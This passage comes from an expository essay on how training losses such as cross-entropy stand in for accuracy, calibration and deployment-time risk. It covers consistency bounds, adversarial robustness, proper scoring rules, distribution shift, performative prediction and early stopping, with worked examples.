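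These bounds also depend less on the model family than they appear to. Mao and colleagues assume that the family can give any single message any scores. The gap then equals the full difference between the best model in the family and the best function of any kind, so the inequality, with the gaps included, compares h with all functions, as the older bounds did. The family changes the formula when it restricts the scores. For linear models whose constant term is at most B in size, Zhong shows that the hinge loss's guarantee weakens by a factor of 1/B when B is below 1.

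A bound with a better rate does not ensure a better classifier either. The mean absolute error, which is 1 minus the predicted probability of the true class, has a bound proportional to the excess loss itself, multiplied by the number of classes. Mao and colleagues trained the same type of image network on several losses. On a dataset with ten categories, cross-entropy reached 92.6% accuracy and the mean absolute error reached 90.4%. On a dataset with 100 categories, cross-entropy reached 70.9% and the mean absolute error only 9.0%. Mao and colleagues attribute the drop to the factor of 100 in the bound and the difficulty of optimizing this loss with deep networks. The second explanation seems more convincing, since a worst-case bound only limits how large the error can be.

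### Messages that an adversary can alter

Spammers change their wording to get past filters. The adversarial loss is a stricter target than accuracy because it counts a message as an error if any change within some small distance ε would make the filter misclassify it. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) notes that optimizing this loss is NP-hard for most families of models, so engineers again need a surrogate. They usually use the maximum of an ordinary convex loss over all the permitted changes to an example.

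*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) concludes that no convex surrogate can be calibrated for this target. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives a very short proof, based on an earlier theorem. A loss φ is consistent with adversarial error on every distribution only if, for a message with even odds of being spam, some score α has a lower expected loss than a score of zero:

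½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) < φ(0)

If φ is convex, the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is at least φ(0), so no convex loss qualifies.

Scores near zero are dangerous here because a small change to a message can flip the sign of its score. Suppose spam and legitimate mail are equally common and evenly spread over the same ball of radius ε. A filter scores every message 1/n, except at the exact center, where it scores −1/n. As n grows, all its scores approach zero and its convex adversarial risk approaches the minimum. But an adversary can move any spam message to the center, where the filter delivers it, and any legitimate message away from the center, where the filter quarantines it. The adversary can therefore make the filter misclassify every message, while a filter that quarantines all mail is wrong only half the time.

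Zhong proves a similar result for limited families, including linear models and networks with one hidden layer. For the usual convex surrogates, any bound that holds on all distributions must allow an excess adversarial error of 1/2 even when the excess surrogate risk is zero.

Frank calls such failures "rather atypical". If the data have a smooth enough distribution, a convex loss is still consistent as long as some optimal attack leaves no region where the two classes are equally likely. Clean labels are not enough to ensure this, because the condition applies to the messages after the attack, and the adversary may be able to move spam and legitimate mail to the same place in the input space.

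Another remedy is to use a nonconvex loss. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) compares the best linear classifiers under the hinge loss and the ramp loss, which is nonconvex because it stops rising once a mistake is large enough. In the paper's example, the hinge-loss classifier had the lower ordinary error rate, but small input changes could flip its predictions on 10.4% of cases, compared with 1.2% for the ramp-loss classifier.

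Mao and colleagues instead took losses such as cross-entropy and added a penalty that grows with how much a small change to the input can alter the differences between scores. On the ten-category images, their method beat TRADES, a leading method at the time, by at least 0.6 percentage points under a strong standard attack, and was more accurate on unaltered images. This is consistent with the negative results because Mao and colleagues' bound compares the new loss with the minimum of a different, non-convex loss, and the new loss may never reach that minimum.

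### The square-root rate and linear-core losses

The square-root bounds for the two-class exponential and logistic losses come from the curvature of these losses at zero. Consider a message whose probability of being spam is (1 + θ)/2. Delivering it instead of quarantining it adds θ to the expected error. For scores α near zero, the expected loss is approximately

φ(0) + θφ′(0)α + ½φ″(0)α²

The minimum value of this expression is φ(0) − θ²φ′(0)²/(2φ″(0)). A filter that scores the message at zero and delivers it therefore has an excess surrogate risk proportional to θ², but an excess error of θ, so the error grows as the square root of the surrogate risk. For the logistic loss, the slope at zero is −1/2 and the second derivative is 1/4, so the excess surrogate risk is about θ²/2. Zhong proves that, under mild conditions, smooth margin losses share this square-root relation near zero, and that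 it extends to smooth multi-class losses such as cross-entropy.

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, avoid the problem by removing the curvature at zero. Their losses follow a straight line for margins between −1 and 1, with a smooth curve attached at each end. One version uses exponential curves:

φ(α) = 2 − α, for −1 ≤ α ≤ 1

φ(α) = e^(1−α), for α > 1

φ(α) = 2 + e^(−1−α), for α < −1

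The pieces meet with equal slopes, so the loss is differentiable everywhere. For the message above, raising the score from 0 to 1 lowers the expected loss from 2 to 2 − θ, while any score of zero or below gives an expected loss of at least 2. A mistake therefore adds at least θ to the surrogate risk, and the excess error can't exceed the excess surrogate risk. The hinge loss has the same guarantee, but its kink slows optimization.

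Mohri and Zhong checked the rates by exact calculation for a biased coin. As the coin got closer to fair, the excess error shrank in proportion to the excess risk under the linear-core loss, and in proportion to its square root under the logistic loss. This advantage shrinks as the straight part of the linear-core loss narrows. If the straight part runs from −τ to τ, the guarantee weakens by a factor of 1/τ, and at τ = 0.00001 the results matched those of the logistic loss. In a test on the ten-category images with corrupted labels, a multi-class version improved on cross-entropy by 2.6%.

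With smooth models, the new losses may have a larger minimizability gap, which would offset some of their better rate. For a message with spam probability η above one half, the ideal score under the exponential version is 1 + ½ ln(η/(1 − η)). Unlike the hinge loss's ideal score, this one can be used to recover η. But it still jumps from −1 to 1 as η passes one half, and Lin's experiments suggest that smooth models can have trouble fitting such a jump.

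### Whether a loss has a target

Whether a loss is a good surrogate depends on the target and the set of models, and it may be a good one only for some kinds of data. People often call cross-entropy "a surrogate for accuracy" as though the target were part of the formula. The linear-core loss is convex, so it has an excellent guarantee for ordinary error but no general guarantee for adversarial error. Zhang and Agarwal gained ten percentage points by changing the scoring functions while keeping the loss and the target fixed.

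A claim that a loss is a surrogate for accuracy has to specify for which models, and Bayes consistency alone cannot show whether the claim is true. If we judge losses only by consistency over all functions and all distributions, the one-versus-all logistic loss is a surrogate for accuracy and the Crammer-Singer loss is not. Yet training with the Crammer-Singer loss produced much more accurate classifiers in Long and Servedio's experiment.

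## Cross-entropy in place of accuracy in deep classifiers

Engineers train nearly all deep classifiers on multi-class cross-entropy. Of the four losses that Zhang and Agarwal compared, it was the only one that passed every test of consistency. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, while cross-entropy also depends on how high that probability is. Cross-entropy therefore distinguishes between equally accurate networks, and it can rank a less accurate network above a more accurate one.

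### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a loss that compares a predicted probability with an outcome. Suppose the true probability that a message is spam is q, and write ℓ(p, q) for the expected loss of predicting p. The rule is proper if

ℓ(q, q) ≤ ℓ(p, q) for every p and q,

so that no prediction does better on average than the true probability. It is strictly proper if every other prediction does worse. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, give two examples of strictly proper losses. One is cross-entropy, also called log loss, and the other is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

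Expected cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probability p equals the true probability q, because its slope with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it.

A loss can lead to the most accurate classifier without being proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. If p is the predicted probability of spam, the mean absolute error is 1 − p for spam and p for legitimate mail. For a message with a 0.7 probability of being spam, its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. The error rate is proper but not strictly proper, because predictions of 0.51, 0.7 and 0.99 all send this message to the same folder, with an expected error of 30%. In an image classifier with 1,000 categories, expected cross-entropy is lowest at a single list of 1,000 probabilities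 for each image, while every list with the same top category is equally accurate.

### Two models and ten items

Suppose two models sort the same ten items into two classes. Model A gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on nine items and 0.0001 on the tenth. Model B gives the true class 0.9 on eight items and 0.4 on the other two, so it misclassifies both.

Model A: accuracy 90%, mean loss (9 × 0.105 + 9.210)/10 ≈ 1.02

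Model B: accuracy 80%, mean loss (8 × 0.105 + 2 × 0.916)/10 ≈ 0.27

An engineer would keep A if choosing by accuracy but B if choosing by cross-entropy. Over 90% of A's loss comes from its single mistake. If A had assigned the true class a probability of 0.2 on that item, its mean loss would be 0.26 and it would beat B on both measures. This is compatible with the consistency of cross-entropy, which concerns models close to the lowest attainable loss.

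### Training after every label is right

Suppose a linear filter already classifies every training message correctly. Doubling every weight leaves its training accuracy at 100% but lowers its cross-entropy, because every margin doubles too. For a message with a margin of 5, the loss falls from 0.0067 to 0.000045. Scaling the weights up further always lowers the loss again, so no finite weights minimize it.

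Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where gradient descent goes in this situation. After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ points toward the separator with the widest margin, the one a support vector machine would choose, and the remainder ρ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The slope of the loss on each example shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so the examples closest to the boundary soon account for almost the whole gradient, and the steps widen the margin on those. This happens very slowly. Going from a thousand steps to a million only about doubles the scores.

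On new messages, the same growth does harm. If the filter gets one wrong with a margin of −5, doubling the weights raises the loss on it from 5.0 to 10.0, although no message has changed folders. Soudry and colleagues also trained a deep network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and tracked it on validation images that they had kept out of training:

| Passes through the training data | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
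|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the error fell by over a quarter, which is the conflict between Models A and B in a real network. Most of the improvement in error came before the network classified every training image correctly, so the margins that widened afterward can explain only a little of it. The theorem covers linear models and, under restrictive conditions, a single layer of a deep network. With the popular optimizer Adam, the weights in a small example did not approach the widest-margin separator.

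Soudry and colleagues advise engineers to decide when to stop training based on validation error rather than validation loss. That is good advice for accuracy, but anyone who wanted to use this network's probabilities would have had reason to stop training much earlier.

### Overconfident and underconfident networks

If a model's probabilities are calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure of failure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort n predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

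ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

On the ten items, Model A has an ECE of 0.19 and Model B has an ECE of 0.20. The scores are close because one item out of ten can add at most 0.1 to the ECE, however confident the mistake, whereas its log loss has no upper limit.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported that the deep networks of the time were badly overconfident. On CIFAR-100, an old five-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.9%, while a newer 110-layer network was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.5%. While training another 110-layer network, they saw the log loss on test images get worse as the classification error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network learned "better classification accuracy at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

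A strictly proper loss can produce bad probabilities because the true probabilities minimize it over the population, while the training code computes it on a sample in which each label gives one class a probability of 1. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that cross-entropy with such labels usually pushes the predicted probabilities toward 1, even though some of the predictions are wrong. A network flexible enough to fit every training label can end up predicting probabilities very close to 1.

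Minimizing cross-entropy can leave a model poorly calibrated even with unlimited data. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a single feature x, where one class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3. A model that always predicts 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the classes. Logistic regression has a lower cross-entropy but is poorly calibrated, because the true probability jumps from 0 to 0.5 to 1 as x increases and a sigmoid curve can't match these jumps.

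Błasiok and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of its outputs, such as turning every 0.9 into 0.8, would lower a strictly proper loss. A deep network can learn simple adjustments with a few extra layers, so after thorough training, few of them should still lower the loss. However, this applies to the loss on the training data, not necessarily on new data. They think this is why older image networks, which fitted small datasets perfectly, were poorly calibrated, while networks trained on enormous datasets are often well calibrated.

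*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer image models tend to be underconfident rather than overconfident on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ConvNeXt, one of the newer models, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. The newer models differ from the older ones in architecture, training data and regularization, and the study did not separate the effects of these differences.

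Overconfidence persists when engineers make many passes over a small dataset. In the experiments of *Socrates Loss* (2026), networks trained on cross-entropy had competitive accuracy, but their expected calibration error (ECE) rose during training. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) found that the Muon optimizer made the margins on training images so large that the training ECE fell almost to zero, while the network stayed very overconfident on new images. They then added penalties that encourage margins to stay large when an image changes slightly. In a network trained with Muon on CIFAR-10, this cut the test ECE from 0.065 to 0.019 and raised accuracy from 80.3% to 81.7%. Large margins on the training images alone are therefore weak evidence that a network's confidence is justified.

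### Repairing the probabilities afterwards

Guo and colleagues found a remedy, called temperature scaling, that takes little computation. After training, engineers divide all the scores by a single number T, which they choose to minimize the log loss on held-out data. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%.

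Adjusting T only partly corrects Model A. The best T, about 5.3, turns its probabilities of 0.9 into 0.60 and the 0.0001 into 0.15. Its mean loss falls from 1.02 to 0.65, still more than twice Model B's. Model A was also most confident about the item it got wrong, and dividing the logits by T does not change that ranking.

Berta and colleagues use an older result that splits the risk of any proper loss into two parts:

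Risk = calibration error + refinement error

Suppose a spam filter assigns a spam probability of 0.9 to every message in a group, and 70% of them are spam. Its expected log loss is 0.765. Changing the prediction to 0.7 would reduce the loss by 0.154, which is the calibration error, and the remaining 0.611 is the refinement error. If half of these messages are 55% likely to be spam and the other half 85%, a filter that gave each half its own probability could lower the loss further, to 0.555. It would still quarantine every message, so its accuracy would remain 70%.

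Calibration error and refinement error reach their minimums at different points in training, so stopping when the validation loss is lowest is a compromise that is best for neither. Berta and colleagues instead stop when the loss after temperature scaling, an estimate of the refinement error, is lowest, and then correct the calibration. They report a lower test loss across several kinds of data and networks.

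Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, try to avoid a separate calibration step by training for accuracy and calibration together with ordinary cross-entropy. They treat the network's last layer as the calibrator and give it its own learning rate. They report accurate, well-calibrated models with no extra parameters. If the result holds up broadly, much of the error in predicted probabilities comes from how engineers minimize cross-entropy rather than from the loss itself.

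### Squared loss instead of cross-entropy

Engineers who cared only about accuracy could choose among many losses. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared the two losses on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision. They kept the settings that other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, except that they changed the learning rate and rescaled the loss when there were many classes. Squared loss was as accurate or more accurate on 22 tasks. On one speech dataset, it lowered the share of wrong words from 10.6% to 9.8%. Cross-entropy had a clear advantage on only one vision network.

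In theory, cross-entropy trains faster than the squared loss when the model turns its scores into probabilities. Suppose a logistic filter gives a spam message a probability p = 0.01 of being spam. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to the raw score is 0.99 in magnitude. The slope of the squared loss has an extra factor of 2p(1 − p), which reduces it to about 0.02, so a confident mistake produces almost no correction. *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) finds a similar factor with many classes and proves that learning with the squared loss can take substantially longer. Applying the squared loss directly to the raw scores avoids this factor, but the model then doesn't output class probabilities.

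Hui and Belkin argued that accurate classification often matters more than good probability estimates, and they did not study calibration. Morosini and colleagues observed that networks trained on squared error were underconfident, which they attributed to squared error not being a proper scoring rule. That explanation can't apply to squared error on predicted probabilities, because that loss is the Brier score, which is strictly proper.

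*h-calibration* (2025) found that neither log loss nor the Brier score was consistently better for recalibrating a trained network, across 17 measures of calibration. Properness doesn't determine which model to choose either. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out that two proper scoring rules can rank the same models differently, and that a complex model can have a low loss because it is accurate rather than well calibrated.

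### Label smoothing and focal loss

Engineers can also keep cross-entropy and change how it ranks models of equal accuracy by using label smoothing, which replaces certain labels with slightly uncertain ones. With two classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for a spam message is 0.95 instead of 1, and the target for a legitimate one is 0.05 instead of 0. The loss on a spam message is then lowest at a score of ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Raising the score to 10 increases the loss from 0.20 to 0.50, so training no longer drives scores upward without limit.

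Focal loss multiplies the log loss by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves. If p is the probability of the true class,

Focal loss: −(1 − p)^γ ln p

With γ = 2, the focal loss is a hundredth of the ordinary log loss when the model assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9, but almost equal to it when that probability is 0.0001. Making correct predictions more confident therefore reduces the focal loss only slightly.

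With two classes, label smoothing and focal loss still lead to the most accurate decisions, but neither loss is lowest at the true probabilities. For a message that is 90% likely to be spam, the best prediction is 0.86 under label smoothing of 0.1 and about 0.69 under focal loss with γ = 2. Both losses favor underconfident predictions, which can offset the overconfidence that comes from fitting the training labels too closely.

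Neither change makes the loss rank models more like accuracy does. Here are Models A and B again, with lower numbers better throughout:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 20% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.02 | 0.27 |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing of 0.1 | 1.07 | 0.35 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Squared loss | 0.109 | 0.080 |

The evidence for these modified losses is mixed. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) proposes a loss that divides each prediction by the model's average confidence in that class across the batch, so raising all the probabilities together does not lower the loss. In its experiments, models trained with this loss were better calibrated than models trained with focal loss in every case but one. That case used only 5,000 training images, and focal loss lost more than a percentage point of accuracy there. Berta and colleagues also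 cite a 2021 finding by Wang and colleagues that changing the training loss can improve calibration before temperature scaling and similar repairs, but not after. If so, engineers who plan to rescale the outputs anyway have little reason to change the loss to improve calibration.

### Side effects or part of the purpose?

One view is that accuracy is the target and everything else cross-entropy does is a side effect. People who choose the final network by its validation error act as if this were true. Hui and Belkin's results partly support it, since square loss, which has different side effects, did about as well.

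The other view is that people want the probabilities because mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Suppose the ten items are X-rays of patients who all have pneumonia, and the two models do equally well on healthy patients. If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, doctors should treat anyone whose probability of pneumonia is above 0.1. With Model B they treat all ten patients, and with Model A they miss one. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 0.5, and doctors would miss one patient with A and two with B.

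Reid and Williamson give the general form of this argument in *Composite Binary Losses*. Let ℓ_c be the cost of a decision when a false alarm costs c, a miss costs 1 − c, and people act if the predicted probability is at least c. Every proper loss that is zero for perfect predictions is a weighted sum of these costs:

ℓ(y, p) = ∫₀¹ ℓ_c(y, p) w(c) dc

The 0-1 loss puts all its weight on the decision threshold c = 1/2, where false positives and false negatives cost the same. Squared loss weights every threshold equally, and log loss weights each by 1/(c(1 − c)). If the model gives a positive example probability p, the example is a false negative at every threshold above p. A false negative at threshold c costs 1 − c, so its weighted cost under log loss is 1/c, and integrating from p to 1 gives −ln p.

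Cross-entropy therefore measures how useful the probabilities would be across all possible costs, including very unequal ones. Half of Model A's penalty of 9.21 on its worst item comes from thresholds below 0.01, where a miss costs at least 99 times as much as a false alarm. That half is irrelevant to a hospital that never faces such unequal costs. Under the squared loss, the same thresholds contribute only about 2% of the penalty. Unequal costs are a good reason to use a strictly proper loss, but not necessarily cross-entropy.

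People who need well-calibrated probabilities often don't have to choose a less accurate network. In Hekler and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and from 0.038 to 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. After scaling, the more accurate network was also better calibrated on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

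## The training sample in place of the deployment population

Choosing a loss still leaves open which cases it should cover. Training code averages the loss over messages that somebody has already collected, while the filter's owners care about messages that will arrive later, perhaps at a different company. Write R_P(f) for the filter's risk over the population P that the sample came from, and R_Q(f) for its risk over the population Q that it meets in use. If R̂(f) is again the empirical risk, then

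R_Q(f) − R̂(f) = [R_P(f) − R̂(f)] + [R_Q(f) − R_P(f)]

R̂ estimates R_P, and the difference between them is noise that shrinks as the sample grows. Using R_P in place of R_Q substitutes one quantity for another, and no amount of data from P closes the gap between them. A company with ten million messages from its English-speaking customers can measure the error rate on those customers' messages very precisely and still know little about the error rate for its Japanese-speaking customers. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) states that minimizing average loss on the source data "offers no protection against this mismatch".

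The sample average is arguably a substitute too. A filter that memorizes every training message and delivers all other mail has a training error of zero, so a useless filter can have the best average. Some people therefore class overfitting as a form of Goodhart's law, by which a measure gets less reliable as people optimize it. More data from P makes memorizing harder and exposes such a filter, but it does nothing about a difference between P and Q. The two steps are worth treating separately because their remedies differ.

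### How far a sample can mislead

For a single model, chosen before anyone looks at the sample, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading error rate:

Pr( |R̂(f) − R_P(f)| > ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of examples, which must be independent draws from P. With M models to choose from, the chance that at least one of them misleads by more than ε is at most M times as large. Setting that chance equal to δ and solving for ε gives

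ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limit is the square root of ln(40,000)/20,000, or about 0.023. All 1,000 sample error rates are then within 2.3 percentage points of their true values, including that of the model with the lowest error on the sample. The limit would be 0.014 for a single model and 0.030 for a million, so it grows slowly as models are added.

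A neural network has far more than a million possible settings. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained one with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the formula gives an ε of about 19, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Theorists have better measures of a family's flexibility than the number of its members, but Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that bounds based on these measures also become vacuous for modern networks.

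If training reached only a small, simple subset of these settings, a bound for that subset would be tight. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing every training label with a random one and retraining with the same hyperparameters. The network still fitted 100% of the training labels, but it got 9.8% of the test images right, about the same as random guessing among ten classes. With the true labels and no regularization, it also fitted 100% of the training images, but got 85.8% of the test images right. On ImageNet, a similar network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

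With random labels, this training procedure produced a network whose training and test error differed by 90 percentage points. Any bound that covers every network the procedure can reach, whatever the labels, must allow for that gap, so it can't explain why the gap was only 14 points with the true labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that if the reachable networks had been simple, they would have failed to fit the random labels. Many researchers now suppose that gradient descent favors simple networks among those that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems concern simple families of models, and say they know of no theorem linking the simplicity of an individual model to low error on new data.

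Engineers avoid the problem by holding some examples out of training. If they train 1,000 networks and compare them on 10,000 held-out examples, the limit of 0.023 applies again, however large the networks are. They can then generalize from the sample to the population in practice, provided nobody used the held-out examples to build the networks. Engineers break that condition whenever they use a test score to decide what to try next.

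### Collecting the test set again

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new set of 10,000 images to test whether the classifiers would score as well on them. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers nearly the same labeling task. Every classifier they tested did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best one fell from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 images, chance would shift a score by only about one point in either direction.

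The classifiers' ranking barely changed on the new images, and each point of accuracy gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. If repeated tuning had inflated the old scores, the newest classifiers should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the two sets probably came from slightly different populations. They also built two other versions of the new set from the same pool of photographs, choosing images that more of the workers had matched to the label. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main version, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third, although all three contained correctly labeled photographs.

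*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching procedure. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the old and new images on how often workers selected them, but they estimated those rates from a limited number of workers, and the noise in the estimates biased the match. Correcting for this left only 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. That is reassuring about the classifiers, but it also means that careful researchers trying to copy a population produced a noticeably different one, and people who deploy classifiers rarely take as much care.

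Small changes in the data may affect models' scores more than their ranking. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) rephrased the questions in language-model benchmarks and found that accuracy changed while the order of the models stayed largely the same. If that held generally, R_P would be a poor estimate of R_Q but still a good way to choose between models.

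### Equal scores, different behavior

Models that perform equally well on data like the training sample need not do so on other data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image network that differed only in the random seed, which sets the arbitrary choices made in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was at best a weak predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

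D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on P. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average infectious period D. Early in an outbreak, case counts depend only on the growth rate β − 1/D. Values of β = 0.3 and D = 10 days give a daily growth rate of 0.2, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2 days. Both fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second predicts about 4.5%.

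They found the same pattern in medicine. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease, identical except for the random seed, varied more in performance on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. They also built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure from data on mostly British patients. A predictor's performance on other British patients was only weakly related to its performance on non-British ones, with a rank correlation of 0.135.

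A loss can therefore be a poor substitute because it fails to separate models that practitioners would rank differently, as well as because it separates models they would rank equally. Cross-entropy on P is almost the same for all 50 networks, but the choice of network would matter to somebody with pixelated photographs. D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with cases in which P and Q conflict. For example, some skin-cancer images include ink marks that doctors drew around suspicious lesions. The best classifier for those images has to use the ink, which will be missing when the classifier examines a patient before the doctor does.

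Both experiments used old networks, but the problem persists. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In the training demonstrations, horizontal pulls happened mostly in front of a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have, and succeeded 44% of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised its success rate to 84%.

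Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, trained small language models on real chatbot requests from one period, place or group of users and tested them on requests from another. A third model judged their answers against those of models whose training data included the tested period, place or group. Across 192 such comparisons, the models trained without that data lost 73% of the time on average, and 88% of the time when the user groups differed. These rates don't measure how much worse the losing answers were, so many of the losses may have been narrow.

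The effect of a distribution shift on accuracy is hard to predict. In *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026), one change in program structure lowered classification accuracy by 12.6% to 15.7% on one dataset and raised it by 1.2% to 2.1% on another.

### Reweighting the sample

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. If engineers know how the mix will change, they can correct for it with importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by how much more common such examples are in Q than in P:

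R_Q(f) = E_P[ (q(x)/p(x)) · ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities (or densities) of the input x in the two populations. Suppose 90% of the training mail is in English and 10% in French, but the office that will use the filter receives equal amounts of each. Each English message gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each French message gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5.

| Filter | Error on English | Error on French | Error on training mix | Error in the office |
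|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 20% | 3.8% | 11% |
| B | 4% | 8% | 4.4% | 6% |

Filter A has the lower error rate on the training mix, but B has the lower error rate in the office. Weighting the training errors gives the correct office error rates, 11% for A and 6% for B, so the weighted training error estimates the office error instead of substituting a different quantity for it. The estimate is noisier because a few French messages receive large weights. By a standard approximation, 1,000 weighted messages provide about as much information as 360 drawn from the office. Weighting cannot help if the training data contains no French mail. It also cannot correct for a change in how likely the same wording is to be spam, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classifies as concept shift.

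Importance weights also have little effect on deep networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the weights affect a network early in training, but that the effect fades once the network separates the training classes. A flexible network can push the loss on every French and English message toward zero, and multiplying a loss near zero by five changes it very little. Penalizing large network parameters restores some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton ask how anyone would know which penalty produces the right correction. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also reports an effect early in training, but little difference in test accuracy in its covariate-shift experiments. Engineers can therefore weight the loss to match the deployment population and still get much the same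 network.

### When deployment changes the population

Sometimes Q does not exist until somebody deploys the model. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (2020), a bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which can influence whether the borrower defaults. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes D(θ) for the population that people encounter after deploying a model with parameters θ. The expected loss in use is then

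PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ ℓ(θ; z) ]

where z is a case, with its features and outcome. The parameters appear twice, since they determine both the predictions and the population.

Suppose a bank predicts the same default probability θ for everyone in some group, and the interest rate it then charges makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.5θ. If it starts by predicting zero, 10% default. It retrains and predicts 10%, and 15% default. Further retraining leads toward 20%, where the prediction is correct. But the expected squared loss is 0.1 + 0.3θ, which is 0.16 when the bank predicts 20% and 0.10 if it keeps predicting zero. The wrong prediction has a lower loss because lower interest rates make borrowers more predictable.

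Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning from steering, and in this example predicting zero lowers the loss by steering. Fewer defaults are good for everyone, but the cheap loans may cost the bank more than they save, and squared loss doesn't measure the money. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives a medical example in which a timely prediction of illness is supposed to help prevent it. If the treatment works, the prediction turns out to be wrong, so a low loss on the population after deployment would be a strange goal.

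### Stopping before the minimum

During training, engineers regularly save a copy of the network, called a checkpoint, and test it on held-out data. With early stopping, they end the run when the held-out score has not improved for a set number of passes through the training data. They often do so while the training loss is still falling, which means they choose not to minimize it.

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives good statistical reasons for stopping training early. It analyzes a linear model with enough parameters to fit all of its noisy training labels. If gradient descent stops at the ideal moment, the model's excess logistic risk goes to zero as the sample grows. If it runs forever, that risk goes to infinity because the weights grow without limit, as Soudry and colleagues described.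 The ideal moment depends on the true parameters, which are unknown, so engineers have to use held-out data to decide when to stop.

The computed loss was arguably never the engineers' objective. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* takes this view and calls optimization "merely a means to an end", but there are several possible replies in defense of the computed loss.

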